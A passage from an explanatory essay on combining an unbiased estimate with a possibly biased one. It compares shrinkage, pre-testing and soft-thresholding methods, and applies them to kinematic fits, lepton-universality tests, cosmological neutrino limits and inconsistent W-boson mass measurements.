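Oberst and colleagues compare such methods using performance curves, which plot each method's MSE, relative to that of the unbiased estimate, against the unknown bias. Each column of the next table is a rough performance curve for the islanders, expressed in typical errors and assuming normally distributed errors and known variances. The direct estimate has a typical error of 949 in every row.

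| Discrepancy δ | Exact constraint | Pre-test | Soft constraint, τ = 500 | Soft thresholding | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 569 | 696 | 593 | 699 | 770 |
| 500 | 696 | 814 | 670 | 753 | 808 |
| 949 | 949 | 1,024 | 839 | 854 | 881 |
| 2,000 | 1,698 | 1,320 | 1,385 | 1,038 | 1,009 |
| 3,000 | 2,467 | 1,166 | 1,970 | 1,081 | 1,018 |
| Very large | no limit | 949 | no limit | 1,085 | 949 |

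Soft thresholding does almost exactly as well as pre-testing when monogamy holds and much better at moderate discrepancies. Pre-testing does better only when the discrepancy is so large that the test almost always detects it. The plug-in rule gains less when monogamy holds but never does much worse than adding the surveys. Soft thresholding and the plug-in rule both break even at a discrepancy of about 1,380, compared with 790 for pre-testing. The soft constraint is the best of the five methods when δ is about as large as the anthropologists expected, but a poor choice when δ is several times larger.

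Armstrong, Kline and Sun judge the methods against an oracle, an imaginary statistician who knows the largest size the bias could have but not its direction. They look for the estimator whose MSE never exceeds the oracle's worst-case MSE by more than the smallest possible percentage. A computer finds it by searching for the pattern of biases that makes the problem hardest. For a variance ratio of 0.41, slightly above the islanders' 0.36, they obtain these results:

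| Method | Largest MSE, relative to the direct estimate | Largest excess over the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | same | 145% |
| Exact constraint | no limit | no limit |
| Pre-test at 1.96 | 87% higher | 134% |
| Pre-test at 1.43 | 39% higher | 82% |
| Plug-in rule | 15% higher | 68% |
| Soft thresholding | 25% higher | 46% |
| Best adaptive estimator | 39% higher | 44% |

Armstrong, Kline and Sun recommend soft thresholding because it comes within two percentage points of the best possible result and has a lower worst-case MSE than the best adaptive estimator. The direct estimate does badly against the oracle because it gives up a large gain in precision when the constraint is true. Pre-testing does badly when the constraint is false, and it does worst when the bias is about two standard errors of the difference used to test for it.

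The 0.41 comes from data on newspapers and voter turnout in US presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. A standard regression, which is reliable if newspapers had the same effect everywhere, estimates the effect of one more newspaper on turnout at 0.26 ± 0.09 percentage points. A method that allows the effect to vary gives 0.43 ± 0.14. The difference is 1.75 standard errors, so a pre-test accepts equal effects and gives 0.24, the most precise combination of the two estimates if effects are equal. Soft thresholding gives 0.36.

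The approach has less to offer when one estimate is far more precise than the other. Armstrong, Kline and Sun take two estimates of how much an extra year of school raises men's earnings. Comparing men with different amounts of schooling gives 7.1 percent, with a standard error of 0.03 points, but more able men may stay in school longer. Using only the differences in schooling that stem from season of birth avoids this problem and gives 10.2 percent, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The two estimates differ by 1.3 standard errors. Soft thresholding gives 7.1 percent, the same as a pre-test, and its worst-case MSE is more than five times that of the imprecise estimate. If the worst-case MSE may be at most 1.5 times that of the imprecise estimate, the answer becomes 8.5 percent. Researchers cannot choose between these answers from the data alone, because the choice depends on how much they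 fear a large bias.

### Simulations of trials combined with patient records

Oberst and colleagues simulated five methods for combining an unbiased estimate with a possibly biased one. They varied the sample size, the two variances, the correlation and the bias, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The plug-in rule had the highest bias threshold in every setting, although a form of soft thresholding did slightly better with some other choices of its limit. No other method had both a better best case and a better worst case than the plug-in rule in any setting.

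In the main example from Oberst and colleagues, the two estimates are independent and equally precise. The plug-in rule stops being worthwhile when the bias reaches about two standard errors of the unbiased estimate, and most of the methods do worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to do harm but still hard to detect. Oberst and colleagues also prove that, for independent estimates with known variances, the plug-in rule's MSE is at most 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate, whatever the bias. The proof allows the biased estimate to be replaced with any number, including the one that does the most harm. That number is one standard error of the difference away from the unbiased estimate, because the rule gives little weight to numbers much further away.

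To express the tolerable bias in medical terms, they built a simulation modelled on SPRINT, a trial that compared two blood pressure targets. They simulated 9,361 trial patients and 100,000 patient records. The more intensive target lowered the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event by 1.64 percentage points. In the simulated records, doctors were more likely to choose the intensive target for patients with a history of chronic kidney disease. This history also affected the risk, but the analyst could not see which patients had it. Adding the records improved on the trial alone as long as kidney disease multiplied the odds of intensive treatment by less than about 2.7. Above that, the combination performed about as well as the trial. A doctor may be able to judge whether a factor of 2.7 is plausible, which is easier than guessing a bias in percentage points.

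### Why no method wins at every discrepancy

Every method in the islanders' table has at least one row where it does worse than adding the surveys. Oberst and colleagues explain why with an extreme example in which the "biased estimate" is an arbitrary constant. Suppose a passer-by who knows nothing about the island guesses that it has 20,000 married people. The guess has no variance, and moving the direct estimate towards it would help if it were nearly right. But the guess contains no information, so no rule for using it should be able to improve the estimate for every possible true value. Charles Stein proved this in 1956 for a single quantity with normal errors.

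A later identity of Stein's shows where the obstacle lies. Let z be the gap in standard errors, and let b be the true discrepancy in the same units. The obvious estimate of b is z, which has an MSE of 1 and corresponds to adding the surveys. Any other rule estimates b as z + g(z) for some adjustment g, and its MSE is

1 + the average of [g(z)² + 2g′(z)],

where g′ is the slope of g. To make the bracket negative everywhere, g would have to slope downwards more steeply than g²/2. If g were −1 at some value of z, it would have to reach minus infinity within the next two units. If g were positive, the same would happen in the other direction. No adjustment can therefore make the bracket negative everywhere. The full proof, which only requires the average to be negative, reaches the same conclusion.

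With three or more quantities, each adjustment can depend on all the gaps together. Suppose the anthropologists survey p islands with the same precision and adjust each zᵢ by −(p − 2)zᵢ/Σz², where Σz² is the sum of all the squared gaps. The brackets for all the islands then add up to −(p − 2)²/Σz², which is zero for two islands and negative for three or more, whatever the survey results. This is the James–Stein estimator, which applies the same fraction of the correction, c = (p − 2)/Σz², on every island. If ten islands each had a gap of 1,000, c would be 0.72.

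The guarantee covers only the sum of the squared errors. On a single island with an unusually large discrepancy, the method can still do worse than adding the surveys, and Oberst and colleagues point out that there is no particular quantity for which it beats the unbiased estimate at every bias. The guarantee therefore helps a government that wants good figures for ten islands overall, but not anthropologists who care about only one.

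### Confidence intervals after a compromise

A method that adapts to the gap has no single standard error, because its error depends on δ. It is particularly misleading to choose an estimate with a test and then report that estimate's interval. In the newspaper example, Armstrong, Kline and Sun calculate that this supposed 95 percent interval can contain the truth as little as 67 percent of the time.

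Armstrong, Kline and Sun cite a proof that any interval with 95 percent coverage at every possible bias must be about as long, on average, as the direct estimate's interval, even when the bias is zero. An adaptive method can therefore reduce the typical error on a monogamous island, but the anthropologists still cannot claim a much smaller margin of error. They could centre the direct estimate's interval on the soft-thresholding answer and report 19,530 ± 1,860. The coverage of that interval would range from a little over 90 percent to about 98 percent, depending on the discrepancy.

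A shorter interval requires an assumption about the size of δ. If the anthropologists are sure that the numbers of married men and women differ by no more than 500, the bias of the constrained estimate is at most 400. Widening its interval to allow for that bias gives 19,800 ± 1,340, which has at least 95 percent coverage for every discrepancy within the bound. Such an interval is shorter than the direct estimate's if the assumed bound is below about 1,150. The soft constraint gives a similar interval, 19,626 ± 1,310, but its coverage is an average over the discrepancies the anthropologists expect. If δ were 2,000, this interval would contain the true value only about 54 percent of the time.

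Macroeconomists face the same choice when they estimate how an economy responds to a shock over the following months or years. A vector autoregression derives the whole response from one model of how economic variables depend on their recent past. Local projections estimate the response at each date with a separate regression, which is usually less precise but relies less on the model. *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (2026) proves that the usual confidence interval from local projections keeps its stated coverage even when the model is wrong enough for a test to detect the error almost every time. The usual interval from a vector autoregression that uses only a short or moderate span of past data can fall far short of its stated coverage when the error is small and hard to detect.

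A confidence interval must also have a clear target, and a false constraint can change what an estimate measures. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) make this point in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, about models that impose more conditions than are needed to produce an estimate. Different methods for estimating such a model target the same quantity with different precision if the conditions hold, but different quantities if they fail.

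On an island with 10,000 married men and 9,000 married women, very large surveys would bring the constrained total close to 19,800 if the women's variance were nine times the men's. If the women's team had the larger budget and the ratio were reversed, the total would approach 18,200, and with equal variances it would approach the true 19,000. The number of women the anthropologists choose to interview would normally affect only the precision of their answer, but under a false constraint it also changes the number they are estimating. Kaido, in *Discussion*, a commentary on this research, also stresses that choices such as weights and tuning parameters shape empirical conclusions.

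## Particle physics: conservation laws and equal decay rates

Lyons uses the islanders to introduce kinematic fitting, a method for analysing particle collisions. A collision turns two particles into several others, and a detector measures the energy and direction of each one. Physicists usually know the total energy and momentum before the collision, and both are conserved, so the totals afterwards must be the same. The measured values rarely add up to these totals exactly because each has a random error. A kinematic fit adjusts the values, within their errors, until they do. It imposes four constraints, one for energy and one for each of the three components of momentum. These constraints are far better supported than the assumption of monogamy on the island, but they can still fail if the detector misses a particle.

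### How a kinematic fit works

Call the measured values m₁, m₂ and so on, their standard errors σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and the fitted values f₁, f₂ and so on. Among all the fitted values that satisfy the constraints, the fit chooses those with the smallest value of

S = (f₁ − m₁)²/σ₁² + (f₂ − m₂)²/σ₂² + …

Each term in S is the square of a shift measured in standard errors, so shifting a precise measurement adds more to S than shifting an imprecise one by the same amount. (If the errors are correlated, S also contains products of different shifts.) For the islanders, the constraint is f₁ = f₂, and S is smallest when both equal 9,900. The men's estimate then shifts by a third of its standard error and the women's by one standard error, so S = 1/9 + 1 ≈ 1.11.

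Lyons gives the example of a slow antiproton bouncing off a stationary proton. Because the two particles have equal masses, conservation of energy and momentum requires them to leave at right angles to each other. The angles between their paths and the antiproton's original direction must therefore add up to 90°. Suppose the detector measures 32° ± 1° and 56° ± 1°. The sum is 2° too small, and because the measurements are equally precise, the fit adds 1° to each, giving 33° and 57°. The standard errors fall to 0.71° because each angle now has two independent measurements, the direct one and 90° minus the other angle. The difference between the angles is still 24° and no more precise than before, since the fit adds the same amount to both. Similarly, assuming monogamy doesn't improve the estimate of the islanders' total when the two surveys are equally precise.

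A fit gains more when some measurements are much better than others. A fast quark produces a narrow spray of particles called a jet, and detectors usually measure a jet's direction well but its energy less well. The fit uses the precise directions to improve the energy estimates. The equations linking directions and energies are usually nonlinear, so the fit can't solve them in one step. *Kinematic Fitting of electromagnetic calorimeter data* (Kolanus, Kohlen and Thoma, 2026) explains that the fit replaces them with linear approximations, solves those, and repeats the process from the new values until S stops changing.

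The smallest S also tests the constraints. If they are true and the errors follow bell curves of the stated widths, S follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of constraints. With four constraints, S exceeds 9.5 in 5 percent of collisions. With one constraint, this is the consistency test from the islander example, since 1.11 is the square of the gap of 1.05 standard errors. A very large S suggests that physicists have misidentified the reaction, perhaps because a neutrino escaped undetected. They can add the neutrino to the fit, but its three unknown momentum components use up three of the four constraints, leaving one to test the fit and improve the other measurements.

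The test can also reject a true constraint if the errors don't follow bell curves. Instruments that measure the energy of photons often lose some of it, so their errors have a long tail on the low side. In a toy simulation with realistic tails, Kolanus and colleagues found far too many correct events with very large values of S. Before fitting, they therefore transform each measured energy so that its uncertainty approximately follows a bell curve. In simulated collisions that produced six photons, this reduced the number of correct events in the lowest range of test probabilities by a factor of three, though some excess remained. The standard method also produced a tail of mass estimates that were too low for a particle called the eta, while the new method gave a more symmetric peak centred on the known mass.

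### A simulation with an unseen photon

In a simulation, physicists can check a fit against the true values, which they can't do in a real collision. Beckmann, List and List (2010), in *Consideration of Photon Radiation in Kinematic Fits for Future e+e- Colliders*, simulated collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, positrons, at a planned accelerator with a total energy of 500 GeV. (One GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.) Most of the collisions produced two W bosons, short-lived particles that carry the weak nuclear force, and each W decayed into two jets. The energies and directions of a pair of jets give the mass of the W, which the simulation set at 80.4 GeV.

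Averaging the two measured masses in each collision, without a fit, gave a peak with a width of 2.05 GeV, which is the typical random error from a single collision. Beckmann and colleagues then imposed the four conservation laws and the constraint that the two Ws have equal masses. This reduced the width to 1.21 GeV and the variance by 65 percent, almost the same fraction as the monogamy constraint removes for the islanders.

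The conservation laws apply to everything the collision produces, but an electron or positron can emit a photon just before the collision. The photon often escapes along the beam pipe, where there is no detector. The jets then have less than 500 GeV between them. A fit that requires them to have the full 500 GeV raises their energies to make up the difference, so the reconstructed W masses are too high.

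The next table shows results for different amounts of lost energy. The exact fit leaves out the photon, while the soft fit allows for one. A fit passes if a value of S at least as large would occur by chance more than one time in a thousand.

| Energy lost to photons | Share of collisions | Exact fit: pass rate | Exact fit: mass shift (GeV) | Exact fit: width (GeV) | Soft fit: pass rate | Soft fit: mass shift (GeV) | Soft fit: width (GeV) |
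|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 GeV | 75% | 53% | +0.63 | 1.19 | 55% | +0.49 | 1.24 |
| 5 to 30 GeV | 11% | 15% | +1.68 | 1.25 | 53% | +0.71 | 1.27 |
| Over 30 GeV | 13% | 0% | none pass | none pass | 47% | +0.64 | 1.21 |

Even the unfitted masses have a shift of +0.78 GeV. Beckmann and colleagues attribute such a shift to imperfections in the curve they fitted to the peak, and a real analysis would correct for it. More importantly, with the exact fit, losing 5 to 30 GeV raises the shift from +0.63 to +1.68 GeV, while the width barely changes. A physicist who looked only at the width would miss the extra 1.05 GeV of bias.

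For a single collision, this bias is still worth accepting, because combining it with the width of 1.25 GeV gives a typical error of 1.63 GeV, compared with 2.07 GeV for unfitted masses in the same group. But physicists average many collisions, and averaging doesn't reduce the bias, just as interviewing more islanders doesn't reduce the bias in that example. With only three collisions of this kind, the average of the exact fits is less accurate than the average of the unfitted masses.

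The goodness-of-fit test removes most of the affected collisions. Only about 4 percent of the exact fits that pass come from the middle group, so the shift for all passing fits is +0.67 GeV, which is 0.04 GeV more than for collisions with little radiation. That 0.04 GeV is still about four times the uncertainty of the most precise measurements of the W mass, which conflict with each other. The test also discards many useful collisions. With the exact energy constraint, 42 percent of all collisions pass, compared with 55 percent without it.

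### Allowing for the photon

One solution is to drop the two constraints that the photon breaks, conservation of energy and of momentum along the beam. Beckmann and colleagues instead keep all five constraints and add a photon to the fit, as if the detector had measured its momentum as zero with a known uncertainty. This is a soft constraint, like the belief that the difference between married men and married women is 0 ± 500.

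The spread of photon energies is far from a bell curve, because most collisions lose almost nothing and a few lose a great deal. Theory predicts this spread, so Beckmann and colleagues can write the photon's momentum in terms of a variable η that does follow a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one:

photon momentum = E_max × P(η)^(1/β), with β = 0.1235.

Here E_max is the most energy one photon can carry, and P(η) is the probability that a normally distributed variable is closer to zero than η. The sign of η gives the photon's direction along the beam. The fit adjusts η together with the jet energies and adds η² to S.

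A photon with 4.5 percent of the maximum energy has η = 1 and adds 1 to S, while one with 69 percent has η = 2 and adds only 4. If the soft constraint had used a bell curve for the momentum itself, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percent of the maximum, the second photon would have added more than 200, and the fit would have had to raise the jet energies instead. With the transformation, the fit can attribute a large energy loss to the photon, but the default is still almost no loss.

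With the soft fit, a loss of 5 to 30 GeV to radiation raises the mass shift by only 0.22 GeV, about a fifth of the increase with the exact fit. Nearly as many fits pass as when there is little radiation, and even collisions that lose more than 30 GeV become usable. However, the peak is about 4 percent wider when there is little radiation.

This depends on describing the radiation correctly. In a second set of simulations, Beckmann and colleagues included beamstrahlung, the radiation particles emit when passing through the strong fields of the opposing beam. Both beams then typically lose energy, but the fit allows for only one photon. In these simulations, losing 5 to 30 GeV to the original kind of radiation raises the soft fit's mass shift from +0.69 to +1.07 GeV. The exact fit does worse for events with that loss, with a shift of +2.19 GeV. The paper suggests that the fit may need a second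 photon.

### Why three constraints gained nothing

Beckmann and colleagues also tried dropping the two constraints that the photon breaks. The remaining three were equal W masses and conservation of the two momentum components at right angles to the beam. The peak was 2.06 GeV wide, no better than the 2.05 GeV from averaging the unfitted masses.

The paper doesn't explain this result, but equal error bars are probably part of the reason. Both Ws decay into the same kinds of jets in the same detector, so their measured masses should be about equally precise on average. Requiring two equally precise estimates to be equal doesn't change their average.

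An argument similar to the one for the equal-mass constraint covers the other two. Suppose the jet directions are exact and every jet energy has an independent error of the same typical percentage. A W's mass is proportional to the square root of the product of its two jet energies, so a 1 percent error in any of the four jets changes the average mass by 0.25 percent. The same error changes the total momentum across the beam by 1 percent of that jet's sideways momentum. The jets' true sideways momenta add up to zero, so their contributions to the covariance between the momentum imbalance and the error in the average mass cancel exactly. The two are therefore uncorrelated, and the fit can't use the imbalance to correct the mass.

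Conservation of energy is different, because overestimating any jet's energy raises both the total energy and the average mass. So if the measured total is above 500 GeV, the average mass is probably too high as well. The cancellation for the other constraints is only approximate, because real jets don't all have the same percentage error, but this difference would explain why nearly all of the gain came from the two constraints that the photon can break.

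The equal-mass constraint is also not quite true. W bosons exist so briefly that, under quantum mechanics, their individual masses vary. Beckmann and colleagues estimate that this spreads the difference between the two masses by 4.3 GeV, about the same as its measurement error of 4.1 GeV. The constraint is therefore often wrong by an amount comparable to the break-even discrepancy, and it would have gained little even with unequal error bars. Beckmann and colleagues also attribute most of the failed fits in collisions with little radiation to the constraint, and recommend modifying it to allow for the natural variation in mass.

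### Do W bosons favour one type of lepton?

The next constraint, which physicists both use and test, is that W bosons should decay almost equally often into electrons, muons and taus. These three particles are charged leptons, and muons and taus are heavier relatives of the electron. About a third of W bosons decay into a charged lepton and a neutrino. The rest decay into quarks, which produce jets of particles called hadrons. The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, predicts nearly equal rates for the three leptons because the W interacts equally with all of them and is much heavier than any of them. Physicists call this equal interaction lepton flavour universality, and *Probes of lepton flavor symmetry and violation with top quarks* (2026), an overview of recent tests, describes it as an axiom of the theory.

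The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the two large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, analysed W decays both with and without this assumption in *Precision measurement of the W boson decay branching fractions in proton-proton collisions* (2022). Most of the Ws came from decaying top quarks. The results are percentages of all W decays:

| Decay | Each rate free | Lepton rates assumed equal |
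|---|---|---|
| Electron | 10.83 ± 0.10 | 10.89 ± 0.08 |
| Muon | 10.94 ± 0.08 | 10.89 ± 0.08 |
| Tau | 10.77 ± 0.21 | 10.89 ± 0.08 |
| Hadrons | 67.46 ± 0.28 | 67.32 ± 0.23 |

Both columns must add up to 100 percent, so measuring the hadronic share amounts to measuring the sum of the three lepton rates. The tau rate is the least precise of the three, as the number of married women was, because taus decay before they reach the detector and physicists must identify them from their decay products. Assuming equal rates lets the electron and muon measurements partly replace the tau measurement. This reduces the standard error of the hadronic share by 18 percent and its variance by about a third. More collisions would have helped much less, because random variation in the number of decays contributes only ± 0.04 to the ± 0.28 uncertainty. The rest is systematic, such as uncertainty about how efficiently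 the detector identifies each type of lepton.

If the errors in the three lepton rates were independent, the constraint would reduce the standard error of the hadronic share from 0.25 to 0.18, or by 27 percent. But all three rates depend on some of the same simulations and detector properties, so they share errors, which limits the gain.

The assumption lowers the hadronic share by 0.14 points. The variance of such a change equals the variance saved, which gives a standard error of about 0.16, so the results with and without the assumption agree. This doesn't show that the assumption is safe, since a discrepancy at the break-even point would usually pass the same test.

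We can estimate the break-even point for the CMS figures by treating the three errors as independent. The lepton total should count each rate once, but with inverse-variance weights the constrained total counts the tau rate only 0.24 times and the other two rates 2.76 times between them. If taus were more common than electrons or muons, the constrained hadronic share would therefore be too high by about three quarters of the excess. Assuming equal rates starts to do net harm when the tau excess reaches 0.22 percentage points, or about 2 percent of the tau rate.

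### The tau excess at LEP

Earlier measurements at the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) had suggested a much larger excess. Its four experiments together measured a tau rate of 11.38 percent, an electron rate of 10.71 percent and a muon rate of 10.63 percent. The tau rate was 1.066 ± 0.025 times the average of the other two, 2.6 standard errors above the theoretical value of 0.9996. If universality were true, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 percent of the time.

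The LEP figures imply a tau excess of about 0.7 percentage points, three times the break-even value for CMS. If that excess were real, assuming equal rates would make the CMS hadronic share too high by about 0.5 points, more than twice its stated standard error of 0.23. Physicists therefore needed better measurements of the lepton rates before they could rely on universality to measure the hadronic share. CMS and ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC, have since made those measurements. The next table gives ratios of decay rates, all of which should be very close to 1.

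| Ratio | LEP | CMS | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau to muon | 1.070 ± 0.026 | 0.985 ± 0.020 | 0.992 ± 0.013 |
| Tau to electron | 1.063 ± 0.027 | 0.994 ± 0.021 | 0.975 ± 0.024 |
| Muon to electron | 0.993 ± 0.019 | 1.009 ± 0.009 | 0.9995 ± 0.0045 |

ATLAS published the tau-to-electron ratio in *Test of lepton flavour universality in W-boson decays into electrons and τ-leptons* (2024). The team looked for taus that had decayed into electrons. A tau travels a short distance before it decays, so the resulting electron's path often doesn't point back exactly to the collision. The electron also tends to have less momentum than one produced directly by a W boson, because neutrinos from the tau's decay carry some away. Because the team counted electrons in both cases, many detection errors affected both rates equally and cancelled in the ratio.

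For muons and electrons, ATLAS used, in effect, a control variate. Experiments at electron–positron colliders had already precisely measured the ratio of muon to electron decays for the Z boson, a neutral relative of the W. In *Precise test of lepton flavour universality in W-boson decays* (2024), the ATLAS team measured the same ratio with their own detector. A difference from the known value would suggest that the detector was better at recording one type of lepton than the other. To correct for this, the team divided the W ratio by the square root of their measured Z ratio and multiplied it by the square root of the known one. The square roots are needed because each of these Z decays produces two charged leptons and each W decay only one.

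The new results favour universality, but the LEP measurements still count as evidence. An inverse-variance average of the three tau-to-muon ratios is 1.002 ± 0.010. The Particle Data Group, which compiles standard values for physicists, gives the same average with twice the uncertainty, ± 0.020, because the measurements disagree. That uncertainty is about as large as the break-even excess of 2 percent, so direct measurements of W decays can't yet show that the constraint is accurate enough to be useful.

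Decays of taus, pions and kaons, which also involve the W's interactions with leptons, provide stronger evidence. The ATLAS team report no significant departure from universality in these decays, with a precision of 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If the same holds for W decays, the discrepancy is far below the break-even point. But the team note that decays of free-standing Ws are sensitive to different kinds of new physics, so the other decays don't settle the question completely.

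The Z offers a closer comparison. *A Combination of Preliminary Electroweak Measurements and Constraints on the Standard Model* (2001) reports LEP results from 1.7 million Z decays into charged leptons and 15.5 million into hadrons. Assuming universality changed the estimated rate of decay into hadrons, which physicists express as an energy, from 1,745.8 ± 2.7 MeV to 1,744.4 ± 2.0 MeV. (One MeV is a thousandth of a GeV.) The assumption added four constraints to the fit, two on the decay rates and two on the leptons' directions. They increased S by 3.9, close to the average increase of 4 expected from four true constraints. Before imposing them, the LEP teams allowed for the tau's larger mass, which makes Z decays into taus about 0.2 percent less common even if universality is exactly true.

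### Using a theory or testing it

The hadronic share of W decays also depends on the strength of the strong force, which binds quarks together, and on a set of numbers that describe how readily the W turns one type of quark into another. If the Standard Model includes every quark, the squares of the six relevant numbers add up to exactly 2.

In the 2022 paper, the CMS team used the constrained hadronic share in two ways. They first took the strength of the strong force from other experiments, 0.1202 ± 0.0010, and calculated a sum of squares of 1.984 ± 0.021, which agrees with the theoretical value of 2. They then assumed that the sum was exactly 2 and calculated the strength of the strong force as 0.095 ± 0.033. The hadronic share provides only one equation, so it can't both test the sum and measure the strength of the strong force. Both calculations also assume universality, so a real tau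 excess would bias both results.

### Neutrino masses in cosmology

Cosmologists depend more heavily on an assumed model, because they can't repeat the history of the universe. For example, they try to measure the sum of the masses of the three types of neutrino. Laboratory experiments show that this sum is at least about 0.06 electronvolts (eV), or roughly a ten-millionth of an electron's mass. Heavier neutrinos would have slightly changed how the universe expanded, so measurements of its expansion can set an upper limit on the sum.

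The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has mapped more than 14 million galaxies and quasars to measure this expansion. In *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025), the DESI Collaboration combined the map with observations of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. If dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density, the neutrino masses add up to less than 0.064 eV with 95 percent confidence. If its density can change over time, the same data give a higher limit of 0.16 eV, because changes in dark energy can offset some of the effect of heavier neutrinos on the expansion.

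Two of the three neutrino masses are close together, but experiments have not established whether the third is heavier or lighter than that pair. If it is lighter, the three masses must add up to at least about 0.10 eV. The limit of 0.064 eV would rule this out, but the limit of 0.16 eV would not. The tighter limit assumes that dark energy has a constant density, whereas the same combined data favour a changing density by 3.1 standard errors.

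## Pooling repeated measurements and clinical trials

A physicist who averages several measurements of a particle's mass assumes that they all have the same true value, much as the anthropologists assume equal numbers of married men and married women. Although every experiment studies the same kind of particle, this constraint is false if one of them has an undetected systematic error, because that experiment in effect measures the mass plus the error. In medicine, a drug's true effect may vary from one trial to the next because trials can differ in their patients, doses and timing.

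The usual error bar does not reflect either problem. In the earlier example from Lyons and Chapon, 0 ± 3 and 1 ± 3 average to 0.5 ± 2.1, while 0 ± 3 and 7 ± 3 average to 3.5 ± 2.1.

### The consistency test and the scale factor

To test the constraint, physicists use the same chi-squared test as in a kinematic fit. S is the sum of the squared distances of the measurements from their weighted average, with each distance in units of that measurement's standard error. If N independent measurements share one true value and have correct error bars, S averages N − 1, which is 1 for the pairs above. S is 0.06 for the first pair and 2.7 for the second. Chance would produce a value of at least 2.7 about 10 percent of the time, so even 0 ± 3 and 7 ± 3 pass a 5 percent test.

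A single bad measurement is harder to detect among many good ones. If one of 20 equally precise measurements is biased by three standard errors, the test rejects the constraint only about a third of the time, because the random errors of the other 19 also add to S. Comparing the biased measurement with the average of the others would detect the bias 83 percent of the time, but physicists would need to know in advance which measurement to suspect.

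If S is somewhat too large, the Particle Data Group keeps the weighted average and multiplies its standard error by a scale factor, √(S/(N − 1)). Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, trace this correction to a proposal Raymond Birge made almost a century ago. The correction assumes that every experiment has underestimated its error by the same factor. For two equally precise measurements that disagree by more than expected, the scaled error is half the gap between them, so the second pair becomes 3.5 ± 3.5.

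Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), in *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, apply the scale factor to the W's width, which describes how much the masses of individual W bosons vary:

| Measurement | Width (GeV) | Weight | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEP | 2.195 ± 0.083 | 14% | 0.49 |
| Tevatron | 2.046 ± 0.049 | 41% | 3.44 |
| ATLAS | 2.202 ± 0.047 | 45% | 1.92 |

The weighted average is 2.137 ± 0.031. S is 5.85, compared with an expected value of 2, so the scale factor is √(5.85/2) = 1.7 and the published result is 2.14 ± 0.05. The scale factor makes the uncertainty more realistic but does not change the weights, so an experiment with a large bias and a small error bar still pulls the average towards its own value.

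### The W boson mass

This problem arose in 2022, when the CDF experiment at the Tevatron, a former collider near Chicago, published the most precise measurement yet of the W's mass. Earlier measurements had agreed well with each other, but CDF's was much higher. Grünewald and colleagues list these results:

| Experiment | W mass (MeV) |
|---|---|
| CDF (2022) | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
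| ATLAS | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| D0 | 80,383 ± 23 |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 |
| LEP | 80,376 ± 33 |

The Standard Model predicts 80,357 ± 6 MeV, nearly seven standard errors below CDF's value. If CDF was right, the theory was probably incomplete.

Physicists from the Tevatron and LHC experiments jointly studied whether CDF's result could be averaged with the others (Amoroso, Andari and colleagues, 2023, *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*). The experiments had used different models of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, so the physicists first adjusted the measurements to a common model. The model that best matched other collider data also had the largest uncertainties, and using it raised CDF's standard error from 9.4 to 16.1 MeV.

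The average of all the results then available, which did not include CMS, was 80,394.6 ± 11.5 MeV. But if the constraint were true, chance would produce at least this much disagreement among the results only 0.5 percent of the time. Amoroso and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving out one experiment at a time. Without CDF, this probability rose to 91 percent and the average fell to 80,369.2 ± 13.3 MeV. When they left out any other experiment, the probability stayed below 2 percent.

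A scale factor would have raised the uncertainty of the full average from 11.5 to about 22 MeV. Amoroso and colleagues considered this unsuitable because the experiments' errors come largely from different sources, so a common underestimate is unlikely. Scaling would also have kept CDF's weight at 41 percent, so 41 percent of any undetected error in CDF's measurement would pass into the average.

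The break-even rule for two estimates applies here too. Adding CDF to the other measurements reduces the MSE only if CDF's bias is smaller than one standard error of the gap between them. That standard error is about 17 MeV, and the observed gap is 63 MeV.

Later measurements have strengthened the case against CDF's value. ATLAS reanalysed its data, and CMS published its first result in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (*Nature*, April 2026). The CMS result is almost as precise as CDF's but agrees with the other experiments. Grünewald and colleagues report that in the joint group's updated combination of May 2026, the probability of so much disagreement among the measurements is 0.06 percent with CDF and 96.9 percent without it. The world average, which leaves CDF out, is 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV and agrees with the Standard Model.

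Nobody has shown what went wrong at CDF, if anything did. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) notes that CDF's new and earlier results are compatible with a probability of only a few percent, mainly because of decays into muons. It suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data may settle the matter. The ± 7.7 MeV rests on the assumption that the other experiments do not share an error of their own. Their results agree slightly better than expected, since a value of S as small as theirs would occur only about 3 percent of the time. But such close agreement is less surprising given that the result that disagreed most was removed.

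Physicists handle such conflicts case by case. Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, test the Standard Model against many measurements at once. They use the scaled error for the W's width and leave CDF out of the W's mass. For the top quark's mass, where the Tevatron and LHC averages differ by about 2.5 standard errors, they use only the more recent LHC value.

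### How often error bars are too small

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined how often stated uncertainties in physics were too small by comparing older published values with later, more precise ones. About 2 percent of the later values should have fallen outside the older 98 percent intervals. For 306 particle properties, the share was 7 percent. For seven other sets of estimates, including fundamental constants such as the speed of light, it ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

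Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired up measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by its standard error. This table shows how often the differences exceeded two and five standard errors:

| Type of measurement | More than 2 standard errors | More than 5 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 5% | 0.00006% |
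| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% |
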